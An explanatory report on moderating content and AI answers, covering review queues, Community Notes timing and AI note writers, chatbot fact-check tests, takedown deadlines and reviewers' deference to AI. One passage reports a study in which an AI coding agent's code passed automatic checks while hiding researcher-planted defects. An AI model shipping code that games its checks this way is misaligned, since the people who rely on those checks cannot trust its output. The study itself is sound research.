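In an example by Lykouris and Weng, half of the texts and 95% of the videos are harmful. Texts stay in circulation 96 times as long, so reviewing a text prevents more harm, and many texts are already waiting when the first videos arrive. Reviewers always choose from the longer queue, and the text queue remains longer, so they almost certainly never see a video. Without any data on videos, the software keeps its starting estimate of zero harm and leaves them all up. In a simulation of 100,000 periods with somewhat different lifetimes, reviewers also saw no videos.

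A common remedy in machine learning is to use optimistic estimates for unfamiliar options. When a type of post is unfamiliar, the software uses the highest estimate of prevented harm that fits the data, so that people will review posts of that type and produce better data. This remedy fails here because videos have such short lives that reviewing one looks less valuable than reviewing a text even on the most optimistic estimate. The calculation includes only the harm that a review prevents now and omits the value of the new data for handling later posts.

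Lykouris and Weng solve this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post of a type that has had too few reviews for the software to determine whether keeping or removing is better. Once that type has enough reviews, its posts stop using the reserved place. Because only one place is reserved, learning takes up few reviews in the long run.

An AI search company could easily make the same mistake. If reviewers saw only answers about elections and medicine, the software would get no feedback on its mistakes about local transport. It might keep rating transport questions as safe simply because no one had checked them.

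Complaints and appeals don't fill this gap, because they cover only the mistakes that somebody notices. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the language models Meta uses for moderation learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Those decisions can teach software about disputed posts, but they don't cover false posts that readers believed.

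### Which item to review first

Once items are in the queue, somebody has to decide their order. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, discuss three rules from existing moderation systems:

| Rule | What goes first | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of violation | The item most likely to break the rules | LinkedIn | Ignores how many people see the item |
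| Current views | The highest probability × views in the last period | Meta | Ignores future views |
| Expected remaining views | The highest probability × predicted future views | A simulator of Meta's system | Can use a review on an item that never spreads |

The rules can rank the same posts very differently. Suppose one post is 90% likely to be false and gets ten views an hour, while another is 30% likely to be false and gets 1,000. The first rule puts the post with ten views first. Ranking by current views puts the other post first, because its expected number of harmful views is 300 an hour instead of nine.

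Counting views is clearly better than ignoring them, but both view-based rules can still review an item too early. Gocmen and colleagues show this with a small example. One text and one video arrive in each period, and there is time for one review. Half of the videos spread and half fade away, but nobody can tell which until a period has passed. The harm from each item, if nobody reviews it, is as follows:

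| Item | First period | Each of the next four periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Video that fades | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Video that spreads | 3 | 6 | 27 |

A new video does more harm in its first period than a text, at 3 units against 2. Its expected total harm is also higher, at 15 units (half of 3 plus half of 27) against 10. Both view-based rules therefore review every new video immediately and never review a text. Each text does its full 10 units of harm, so the average harm is 10 units per period.

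It is better to let each video run for one period. This costs 3 units per video. If the video spreads, the reviewer removes it before it can do any more harm, and that period's text goes unreviewed. If the video fades, it needs no review, and the reviewer can check the new text instead. Half of the texts therefore go unreviewed, at a cost of 10 each, and the average cost per period is

3 + ½ × 10 = 8.

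Waiting saves 20% because it avoids reviews of videos that would have done no further harm. Unlike a fixed hold on software packages, waiting leaves the item in use, and the operator accepts some harm to learn where a review will be most useful.

The advantage of waiting depends on how much harm comes early. If a video did more than 5 units of harm in its first period, waiting would allow more than 10 units of harm, and the reviewer should check every new video at once. The reviewer should also do this if more than 70% of videos spread. Breaking news often gets most of its views in the first few hours, so there may be little harm left to prevent by the time an operator knows that a story has spread.

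### Putting a price on a review

Gocmen and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general rule. They give each item a priority number, or index, and review the items with the highest numbers first. The index is the harm an item will do in this period plus the harm it is expected to do later, but each possible future counts for no more than the price of a review. If an item becomes very harmful later, the operator can still pay that price and stop it then. In symbols,

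*Index*(*i*) = *c*(*i*) + the average over possible next states *k* of min{*γ*, *Index*(*k*)}.

Here *c*(*i*) is the harm this period from an item in state *i*, and *γ* is the value of a review when reviewers are scarce. The operator calculates *γ* from the rates at which items arrive and people review them. In the example, *γ* is 10, because an extra review would go to a text and prevent 10 units of harm. A new text also has an index of 10, a new video has an index of 3 + ½ × 10 = 8, and a video that has begun to spread has an index of 16. The reviewer therefore takes spreading videos first, new texts second and new videos last, which is the order that results in 8 units of harm.

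For real platforms, Gocmen and colleagues suggest a simpler version:

*Index* = probability of violation × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, capped at *γ*).

The cap stops a small chance of enormous popularity from dominating the ranking. Setting *γ* to zero gives the rule based on current views, and removing the cap gives a rule close to the one based on expected remaining views.

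They tested this version on the daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos. About 100 items arrived each simulated day, and reviewers could check between 1% and 20% of them. The new index led to at least 3.6% fewer views of violating content than either view-based rule, and it could match their results with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. The saving in hours is larger because reviewers check the most important items first, so each additional review prevents fewer views than the last and even a small reduction in views takes many more reviews.

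The views were real, but the researchers generated each video's probability of a violation by drawing a random number between zero and one, so about half of the videos broke the rules. They also assumed that violations were unrelated to popularity, but false stories might spread differently from true ones. The improvement was smaller in another simulation, which used online advertisements.

Two of the four authors work at Meta, and a research agreement between Meta and MIT supported the work. This gave them good knowledge of current practice but also connected them to a company that could benefit from the method. The results are promising for a platform with long-lived videos. They provide less evidence about news, because the simulation measured views by the day and could not test decisions an editor must make within an hour.

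### When the risk score is poor

The benefit of sorting depends on how well the risk score separates safe items from risky ones. The calculation at the start of this section assumed perfect separation. If instead half of the risky items end up in the unreviewed tier and an equal number of safe ones take their places in the queue, the average loss rises from 0.20*B* to 0.60*B*, only slightly less than the 0.66*B* from releasing everything and reviewing it all afterwards. If the score is no better than chance, the loss is 0.85*B*, hardly less than the 0.88*B* from reviewing nothing.

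AI answers would be better scored on both how well they agree with their sources and whether those sources cover the same event, place and date as the question. A score based on agreement alone would put many of the Stanford audit's wrong answers in the safe tier, because they matched a related page with different facts.

Gocmen and colleagues added random errors to the violation probabilities, and their index kept its advantage. Random errors do limited damage because some scores end up too high and others too low. Scores that are always too low for Hindi answers do more harm, because reviewers keep checking other items instead. If the software then learns only from the reviewers' decisions, it may never detect the error.

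People who want to spread false information can also study the score, and could then copy the style of low-risk pages or post on a site the system trusts. Meta says its new AI systems are suited to areas such as scams and illicit drug sales, where people constantly change their tactics. AI can respond to new tactics faster than a large human team, but only after there is evidence that the old score no longer works.

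### Rare errors among safe items

Even a good score leaves some errors in the low-risk tier, and a very large tier can contain many. TikTok's 184 million removals in three months were about 0.5% of uploads, which implies roughly 37 billion uploads. If one in a thousand of the remaining videos broke a rule, about 37 million would have stayed up in violation, a fifth as many as TikTok removed.

TikTok does publish a figure for the opposite mistake, removing videos that should have stayed up. It reinstated 8.8 million videos, equal to 4.8% of the quarter's removals. Reinstatements are little help in estimating errors in the low-risk tier, because creators don't complain when TikTok wrongly leaves their videos up. An operator can estimate those errors only by checking a random sample.

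Ranking by reach makes rare questions especially likely to go unreviewed. A million different questions with one reader each still reach a million people, even though Google had a point when it objected that NPR's propaganda questions were rare. Reviewers can't check a million answers individually, but they might check a source that many of them share.

The severity of harm can matter more than the number of readers. If a false answer about a drug interaction could kill someone, a 0.1% error rate may be too high even for a question that only ten people ask. The score should therefore multiply probability, harm and reach, and some topics may need a human check whatever their score. Mandatory checks make sense for a short list of topics, but each topic added leaves reviewers less time for everything else.

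### Surges in breaking news

Breaking news strains tiered review the most because more items arrive and the software can't classify as large a share of them confidently. Suppose a team can review 100 items an hour. On a normal day, 1,000 items arrive each hour and the software can't classify 8% of them confidently, so 80 join the review queue. In the simple queueing model used earlier for Wikipedia, the average time from arrival to decision is three minutes.

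Then an earthquake doubles arrivals to 2,000 an hour and raises the uncertain share to 20%, so 400 items now join the queue each hour, five times as many as before. After four hours, 1,200 items are waiting, and reviewers will reach the last of them 12 hours later. If views halve every two hours, that item will have had 98% of its views by then.

The rule that Lykouris and Weng propose would prevent such a backlog by admitting only the items with the most harm at stake as the queue grew. But the team could still review only 100 items an hour, and the other 300 would depend on the software when its judgement was least reliable. The company therefore needs a separate rule for items left out of the queue. For example, it could replace an uncertain casualty figure with "not yet established" and publish an uncertain football score with its source.

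The software may also misjudge which items belong in the queue. Lykouris and Weng's model allows arrivals and the number of reviewers to change over time, but assumes that the harm from each type of post follows a stable pattern. An earthquake can break that pattern within minutes. Photographs of collapsed buildings might usually be genuine, then suddenly include many old pictures from other disasters. Software relying on the previous month's reviews would be too confident that the photographs were genuine.

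The index that Gocmen and colleagues propose has a different weakness. Its calculation of the value of reviewers' time depends on steady arrivals and review capacity. That value rises in a surge. If the company keeps using the normal value, the cap on future harm will be too low, and the ranking may fail to distinguish a story that will reach a million people from one that will reach 50 million. Gocmen and colleagues leave changing arrivals for future research.

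Grouping items that make the same claim can reduce the work faster than adding reviewers, because few companies can find and brief five times as many within an hour. Facebook said in 2020 that its software already helped it act on identical reports without reviewing each one separately. If 400 uncertain answers an hour repeated only 40 different claims about the earthquake, the team could check every claim with time to spare. But the software would have to recognise the same claim in different words, and a reviewer's mistake would affect every answer in the group.

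## Whether corrections arrive in time and undo the harm

How much harm a correction prevents depends on how soon it appears and how well it works. The best evidence comes from X (formerly Twitter), where posts appear at once and users can later attach Community Notes, short corrections with sources, to misleading ones. Volunteers must approve a note before it is shown, and people keep sharing the false post in the meantime.

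### The path of a note

Since June 2024, any X user has been able to request a note on a post. During the feature's pilot, if a post less than 24 hours old drew enough requests relative to its views, X showed the requests to its "top writers", contributors with a record of helpful notes. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (Pilarski and Pröllochs, 2026) found that top writers then produced notes sooner. But *Request a Note*, a study of 98,685 posts on which users had requested notes, found that only 12% received one from a top writer in response.

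A contributor or, since September 2025, an AI system drafts the note. At first only other contributors can see it. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X publishes it if "enough contributors from different points of view" find it helpful.

X infers those points of view from people's past ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core formula, which predicts each rating as

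*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, and *i*ᵤ is the rater's general generosity. The rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, and the note's, *f*ₙ, are positions on a scale with two opposing sides. Their product accounts for people liking notes that suit their own side. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, measures how helpful people find the note whatever their side, and it normally has to reach 0.40. If fifty people from one side praise a note and nobody from the other does, the formula attributes much of the praise to their shared viewpoint, and *i*ₙ stays low.

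X recalculates these scores about once an hour and holds a successful note for another 30 to 60 minutes before the public sees it. Most of the delay comes earlier. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, timed the notes on 25,484 health posts:

| Share of cases | Post to first note | First note to first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 25% within | 3.4 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 50% within | 10.4 hours | 7.2 hours |
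| 75% within | 23.0 hours | 18.4 hours |
| 90% within | 49.1 hours | 76.4 hours |

Because 87.9% of the notes never got a verdict of "helpful" or "not helpful", the last column describes only the minority that attracted enough raters.

Contributors can keep rating a note for two weeks, so a published note may not stay up. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on health and politics were more likely to do so.

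### How much a note reduces sharing

Three studies have estimated what happens to a post after a note appears. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) compared posts whose notes had just passed the publication threshold with posts whose notes had just missed it. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 6,757 posts with notes to a weighted average of posts that had been spreading in the same way but never got a published note. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) paired posts with similar authors and content, where only one post in each pair had a published note.

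| Study | Posts from | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | December 2022 to December 2023 | 49% | 16% |
| Slaughter and colleagues | March to June 2023 | 46% | 12% |
| Chuai and colleagues | October 2022 to June 2024 | 61% | 15% |

None of these studies was a randomised experiment, and posts whose notes failed may have been less misleading originally. But three different methods gave similar results, so a note probably cuts later sharing by about half. X ran a randomised test when it launched the programme and found a smaller effect, a fall of 25–34% in individual decisions to like or repost. The two findings are compatible because preventing one repost also prevents the reposts that would have followed from it.

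The totals in the last column are much smaller because notes come late. In the data that Renault and colleagues used, posts got half of their retweets in the first five hours. Notes took about 15 hours on average to appear, and by then a post had typically got almost 80% of its reach. Halving the remaining 20% would reduce the total by only 10%. The actual reduction was larger, at 16%, because widely seen posts tended to get their notes sooner.

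Slaughter and colleagues grouped the notes by how soon they appeared after the post. Notes that appeared within 12 hours cut a post's total reposts by 25%, and those that took 12 to 23 hours cut them by 12%. Notes that appeared after 47 hours cut reposts by only 0.1%, and their posts gained new views 14% faster than they would have without a note, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post. Posts that were corrected quickly may differ from the others in other ways, but Chuai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulation, estimating that showing every note two hours after the post would have cut total reposts by 52%.

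The drop in reposts also overstates how much notes limit exposure. New views fell by only 13.5% after a note, and total views by 5.5%. When these studies were done, X did not automatically reduce a post's reach when it received a note. Later viewers still saw the false claim, though with a correction beneath it.

Most people who see a post before it is corrected never see the correction. X notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later gets a note, but few viewers interact with a post in these ways. The posts that Slaughter and colleagues followed averaged 2.73 million views and about 18,000 likes, reposts and replies combined, so X could send at most one notification for every 150 views.

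A note can also lead the author to delete the post, which reduces further exposure more than the note alone. Renault and colleagues found that authors had deleted 15.8% of posts whose notes scored just above the threshold, compared with 8.6% of those just below it.

### What AI writers changed

X opened note writing to AI systems on 2 September 2025. Anyone can run an AI writer, but it has to pass quality checks before its notes go to raters, and its daily limit depends on how many of its notes people find helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of helpful notes per day, counting human and AI notes together, had risen by 86% by September 2026. X's own team wrote the paper. AI writers may not account for the whole rise, because in November 2025 X also introduced a second scoring model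 that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

AI writers choose their subjects from four feeds of suspicious posts. A post enters the largest feed on weak evidence, such as one user asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether it is true. As more people question it, the post moves into smaller feeds:

| Feed | What puts a post there | Posts per day | Median age of posts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests, highest demand | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
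| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | One indirect sign of doubt | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

Coverage is the share of posts with helpful human-written notes that also appeared in the feed. An AI writer that waits for the small feed gets a short list of posts that probably need a note, but half of them are more than ten hours old. In the largest feed, a tenth of the posts are no more than nine minutes old, but the writer has to sort through 57 times as many posts.

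X's own system, the Community Writer, uses all four feeds. A model first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note and discards 83% of the largest feed. Two versions of Grok then research the remaining posts and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became helpful. When another writer covered the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. It also wrote notes on posts where no person had proposed one. Of all posts with a helpful note, 42% had no human proposal.

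When a post is very new, there may be little evidence yet that it is false. If the Community Writer first handles a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can try again after another 45 minutes, by which time users may have requested a note or suggested sources. These second attempts take few resources, but over four weeks they led to helpful notes on only 58 posts, compared with 946 from first attempts in the largest feed.

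*Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that researches and writes a health note in under two minutes on average. If it started as soon as a post appeared, it could remove almost all of the 10.4-hour delay that Wu and colleagues measured before the first note, though people would still have to rate the note.

### Why notes wait for ratings

A note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will publish it, and more than half of the notes without a verdict have fewer. Laprevotte shows that good notes often need many more than ten. Let *r* be the average amount by which raters score a note above what their generosity and viewpoints would predict, and let *k* be the number of ratings. The note's score is then

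*i*ₙ = *r* × *k*/(*k* + 8.97).

The formula treats every note as if it started with about nine ratings of zero. If *r* is 0.6, ten ratings give a score of 0.32, below the required 0.40, and the note needs 18 ratings to pass. If *r* is 0.5, it needs 36. This stops a handful of friends from publishing a note, but it also holds back good notes on posts that few contributors see.

Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met all the other core requirements. About a third had a high enough average but too few ratings. Waiting longer often wouldn't have helped, because 44% of those old enough to follow for at least 180 days received no ratings from qualified contributors after the first day.

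More AI drafts could make this shortage worse by spreading the same volunteers over more notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had been falling since May 2024, before AI writers arrived. The Community Writer avoids some of the problem by deleting its weak notes, sometimes after only three ratings. It produced 52% of the helpful notes using 22% of all ratings, so AI writing can also save volunteers' time.

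X's experiment with notes written jointly by people and AI shows how easily a design can waste ratings. Grok drafts a "collaborative note", contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that the revisions improved the notes, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Each new version needs new ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version returned to rate the second. The notes may also have had harder subjects, since three-quarters of the posts had attracted no other kind of note.

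### Publishing by precedent

One way to save ratings is to accept less evidence. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong as that of notes X has published before. The rule compares notes on eight measures, four for each side of the viewpoint scale: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters far from the centre. A note passes if it meets these conditions:

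- It does at least as well on all eight measures as each of five notes that X published earlier.
- No note that raters rejected did at least as well as this one on all eight.
- Its total support is worth about eight typical ratings.
- It would still pass if one more person rated it as badly as the system allows.

Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026 in the order they arrived. The rule published 105,019 notes, compared with X's 91,670. These included three-quarters of the notes X had published and 35,945 that it had not. Laprevotte judged quality using ratings from people whom X had shown notes at random. These raters found 85.8% of the added notes helpful, about the same as the 86.5% for notes that only X published, but less than the 92.0% for notes that both published.

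For notes that both the rule and X published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, which would prevent little sharing. Chuai and colleagues put the median delay before a note at 18.1 hours and the half-life of reposts at 6.25 hours. If reposts decline steadily at that rate, 13.4% are still to come when the note appears, and 14.8% if it appears 0.9 hours earlier. Since a note prevents about half of later reposts, the earlier note would prevent less than 1% of all reposts. The mean lead was much longer, at 9.3 hours, because the rule saved the most time on X's slowest notes, when there was little sharing left to prevent. The rule helps more by publishing additional notes, many of which would otherwise never have appeared.

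In Laprevotte's tests, which added the rule to X's existing system, the rule also made it harder for a few dishonest raters to suppress notes but easier for them to get notes published. One established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, while five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their targets published, up from 4.0%. Because the tests were replays, they can't show how people would have rated a note after seeing it in public.

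### Whether corrections change beliefs

People who stop sharing a claim may still believe it, but experiments suggest that notes also reduce belief, at least for a while. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who saw either a note or a related news article were less likely to believe misleading information than people who saw neither. Notes worked better than articles against positive rumours, while articles worked better against negative ones. *Trust the crowd* found that crowdsourced fact checks reduced confidence in false claims about homelessness as effectively as fact checks by experts.

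A correction can also help people who have already read the false claim. In *Timing Matters When Correcting Fake News*, Brashier and colleagues (2021) showed people true and false headlines with a "true" or "false" tag before, during or after each one. A week later, people who had seen the tags after the headlines made about 25% fewer mistakes about them than people who had seen no tags. The reduction was only 9% for tags shown with the headline and 6% for tags shown before it. But the tags shown afterwards came within seconds and everybody saw them, whereas corrections on X come hours later and most early viewers never see them.

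Corrections seem to have less effect on what people who post false claims go on to post. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no measurable improvement in corrected users' later posts. A platform therefore can't count on corrections to reduce the number of errors it has to handle later.

All this affects the choice between checking first and releasing at once. In the earlier loss model, checking first was better when more than 4.8% of items were false. That assumed a correction ended all further harm. If it only halves the harm from the 25% of views that come after a four-hour review, releasing first costs

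*pH*(0.75 + ½ × 0.25) = 0.875*pH*,

and the threshold falls to 4.1%. With a one-hour review it falls to 2.2%, because more of the views come after the correction.

The model also assumes that nothing can be done for people who saw the error before the correction. If the correction also reached enough of them to undo a quarter of the earlier harm, the threshold would rise to 5.2%. Telling early readers about a mistake can therefore matter more than improving the label for later readers.

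### Full Fact's test of chatbots

In February 2026, Full Fact began testing whether its corrections reached AI answers. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check on it, and again afterwards. The results, released in August, list 39 major errors from the first five months, with some entries covering several models. Of these errors, 33 came before the fact checks were published and six came after.

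Many errors concerned pictures and videos. ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model treated a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and all three corrected the error after the fact check. Grok also used Full Fact's work to correct its claim that an AI-generated picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, was real, but two Gemini models continued to treat it as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor.

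The fall from 33 errors to six suggests that fact checks help, and in several cases the chatbots cited them. The size of the effect is uncertain because other news outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed. Full Fact also didn't say how many questions it asked in total, so the error rate is unknown.

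OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces, which differ from the products most people use. OpenAI added that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, Gemini consistently debunked them. But Google ran that test after Full Fact contacted it, so the result doesn't show what Gemini's users would have read when the claims were new.

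### Why an AI answer can keep a corrected error

Full Fact's results don't show why some errors survived, but there are several possible causes. The simplest is that the AI system answers from an outdated stored copy of the page, as the search tools that Chen and colleagues tested did. The publisher can't recall those copies.

The system may also rely on a page that was never corrected. When a newspaper corrects a story, sites that rewrote it often don't update their versions. If ten pages carry the story, only the original has a correction, and the system picks three of the ten at random, it will miss the correction 70% of the time. If it accepts the version on most of the three pages, it will repeat the error even when it finds the corrected one.

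Sometimes the system doesn't search at all, because the model learned the false claim in training and treats it as settled. A correction on the web can't change the model until the company retrains it. Even when the system does search, it may not match the correction to the question. A user who saw a video falsely captioned as a protest in Albania might ask about the protest, while the fact check describes the video as "football fans in Spain". An error can also persist within a conversation, because the chatbot uses its first answer as part of the text for writing the next one.

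Each cause needs its own remedy. A company can refetch any page that has recently changed, group rewritten stories with their original, and make the model search whenever a question concerns recent events. A chatbot company that stores conversations also has an advantage over X in reaching people who have already seen an error, because it could find the answers that relied on a corrected page and show those users the correction when they return.

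### The Christchurch video

Removing the original item does little good if people have already copied it. On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. By the company's account, fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video soon after the police contacted the company, and by then it had about 4,000 views.

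Users were already sharing copies. In the next 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million of them. Its software blocked 1.2 million during upload, but the other 300,000 went online before the company took them down. People had cropped the video, filmed it from a screen or edited it in other ways, and Facebook eventually identified more than 800 visually distinct versions. YouTube had a similar problem and temporarily let software remove suspected copies without human review, accepting that this would also take down some legitimate videos.

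A faster report would have prevented some of the 4,000 views, but one viewer with a saved copy was enough to start the later spread. The average harm of an early view is therefore a poor guide for material that people want to save and share. For such material, the case is strongest for checks before release, such as limits on who can broadcast live, and for software that recognises copies during upload.

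### Legal deadlines for removal

Several governments now set time limits for taking down the most harmful material:

| Law | Material | What starts the clock | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on terrorist content online | Terrorist content | An order from a national authority | 1 hour |
| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images shared without consent, including AI fakes | A valid request from the person shown or their representative | 48 hours |
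| India's IT Rules | Unlawful content | A court or government order | 3 hours |
| India's IT Rules | Nudity, sexual acts and impersonation, including altered images | A complaint from the person affected or their representative | 2 hours |

The EU limit has applied since June 2022. American platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up their removal process. In February 2026, India shortened its limits, which had been 36 hours for official orders and 24 hours for personal complaints.

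All these time limits start when the platform receives a notice, which may come long after publication. In Christchurch, a one-hour limit that began with the first user report would have expired 89 minutes after the broadcast started. The EU limit would have started even later, because it begins with an official order rather than a user's report. If new views of a post halved every six hours, roughly as reposts do on X, and the notice came immediately, 11% of the views would occur within a one-hour limit, 29% within three hours and more than 99% within 48 hours. The American limit can still spare a victim years of further exposure, but it will rarely prevent the initial surge in views.

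A shorter limit doesn't always mean a harder decision for the platform. An EU authority judges the material before it sends an order, so the platform mainly has to find and remove it. Under the American law, the platform has two days and must itself decide whether a private request is valid. India's two-hour limit is the most demanding of the three because it also applies to private complaints but leaves almost no time to investigate. A platform that can't decide in time has good reason to remove the material anyway. The American law makes that choice safer by protecting platforms that take down lawful material in good faith.

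## Whether reviewers catch errors at the speed required

A deadline can make a reviewer work faster without making errors easier to see. How many errors people catch in AI output depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about what to count, although the rules were on the screen.

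Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables. Reuters's journalists do an easier kind of check, comparing a number with a highlighted passage, but they may have only a second or two for it. Beck and colleagues did not test anyone at that speed.

### Defects that pass the first test

In a smaller experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each write six short programs with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five. An operator therefore can't rely on reviewers'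 confidence to decide which items need a second look.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the extra time went into the repair itself, so the gap doesn't show that another five minutes would have helped participants who missed the defect. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Participants who often delegated work to AI did no better than the rest.

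A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The samples are small, but this may be a problem for reviewers of systems that are usually right, because they rarely see such failures.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests measuring reviewers' alertness by planting known errors in the material they check. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, though with so few errors the true rate could easily be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. An operator who planted only wrong digits, for example, would have greatly overestimated how well Beck's participants applied the rules.

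### Deferring to a confident answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Shaw and Nave measured something similar in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had set up to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others.

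People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When they consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. Some of them would have given the same wrong answer unaided, so the drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

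Expertise reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

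People seem to defer less if they commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells themselves, then saw an AI's estimate. They gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. This rate includes cases in which the AI was right, so it understates how persuasive the wrong suggestions were. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also had people answer first, and compared the US Military Academy with the general public. One group switched to incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%.

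Answering first takes time, however. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people in a hurry worked faster when they saw the AI's advice at the start than when they saw it after giving their own answer, but they also overrelied on it more often. A news desk could have its reviewers find the key figure in a document before showing them the AI's draft, but the alert would go out later.

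### What time pressure and incentives change

Reviewers with less time don't always defer more to the AI. The pathologists abandoned correct judgements about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their errors were larger when they had to hurry. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) summarises two earlier experiments with opposing results. In one, people with more time were better at moving away from an AI's wrong prediction. In the other, people who had already made a decision were more likely to accept the AI's advice when they had longer to think.

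Shaw and Nave found that people kept adopting the chatbot's wrong answers under time pressure, and even when the researchers rewarded correct answers and gave feedback after each puzzle. Their three experiments had more than 1,300 participants in total, according to Wharton (2026), the business school where they work. Since people also deferred without a time limit, giving reviewers more time won't solve the problem unless they use it to look for evidence.

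The evidence on paying for accuracy is mixed. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the top tenth, but it made no difference. The bonus may have been too small, or the rules too hard. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), money made people more likely to override wrong advice. But even when money was at stake, people with AI advice said "I don't know" less often than people without it. This matters especially for breaking news, where a reviewer often needs to conclude that nobody knows yet.

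Task design can also discourage corrections. People reported fewer errors when Beck and colleagues required them to supply the correct figure for each one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, largely when the predictions were wrong.

Human review can work very well when reviewers have something definite to check the text against. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But checking takes time, and clinicians in a separate simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Omissions may be the hardest errors to find because nothing on the page looks wrong.

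### A company that doubled its output

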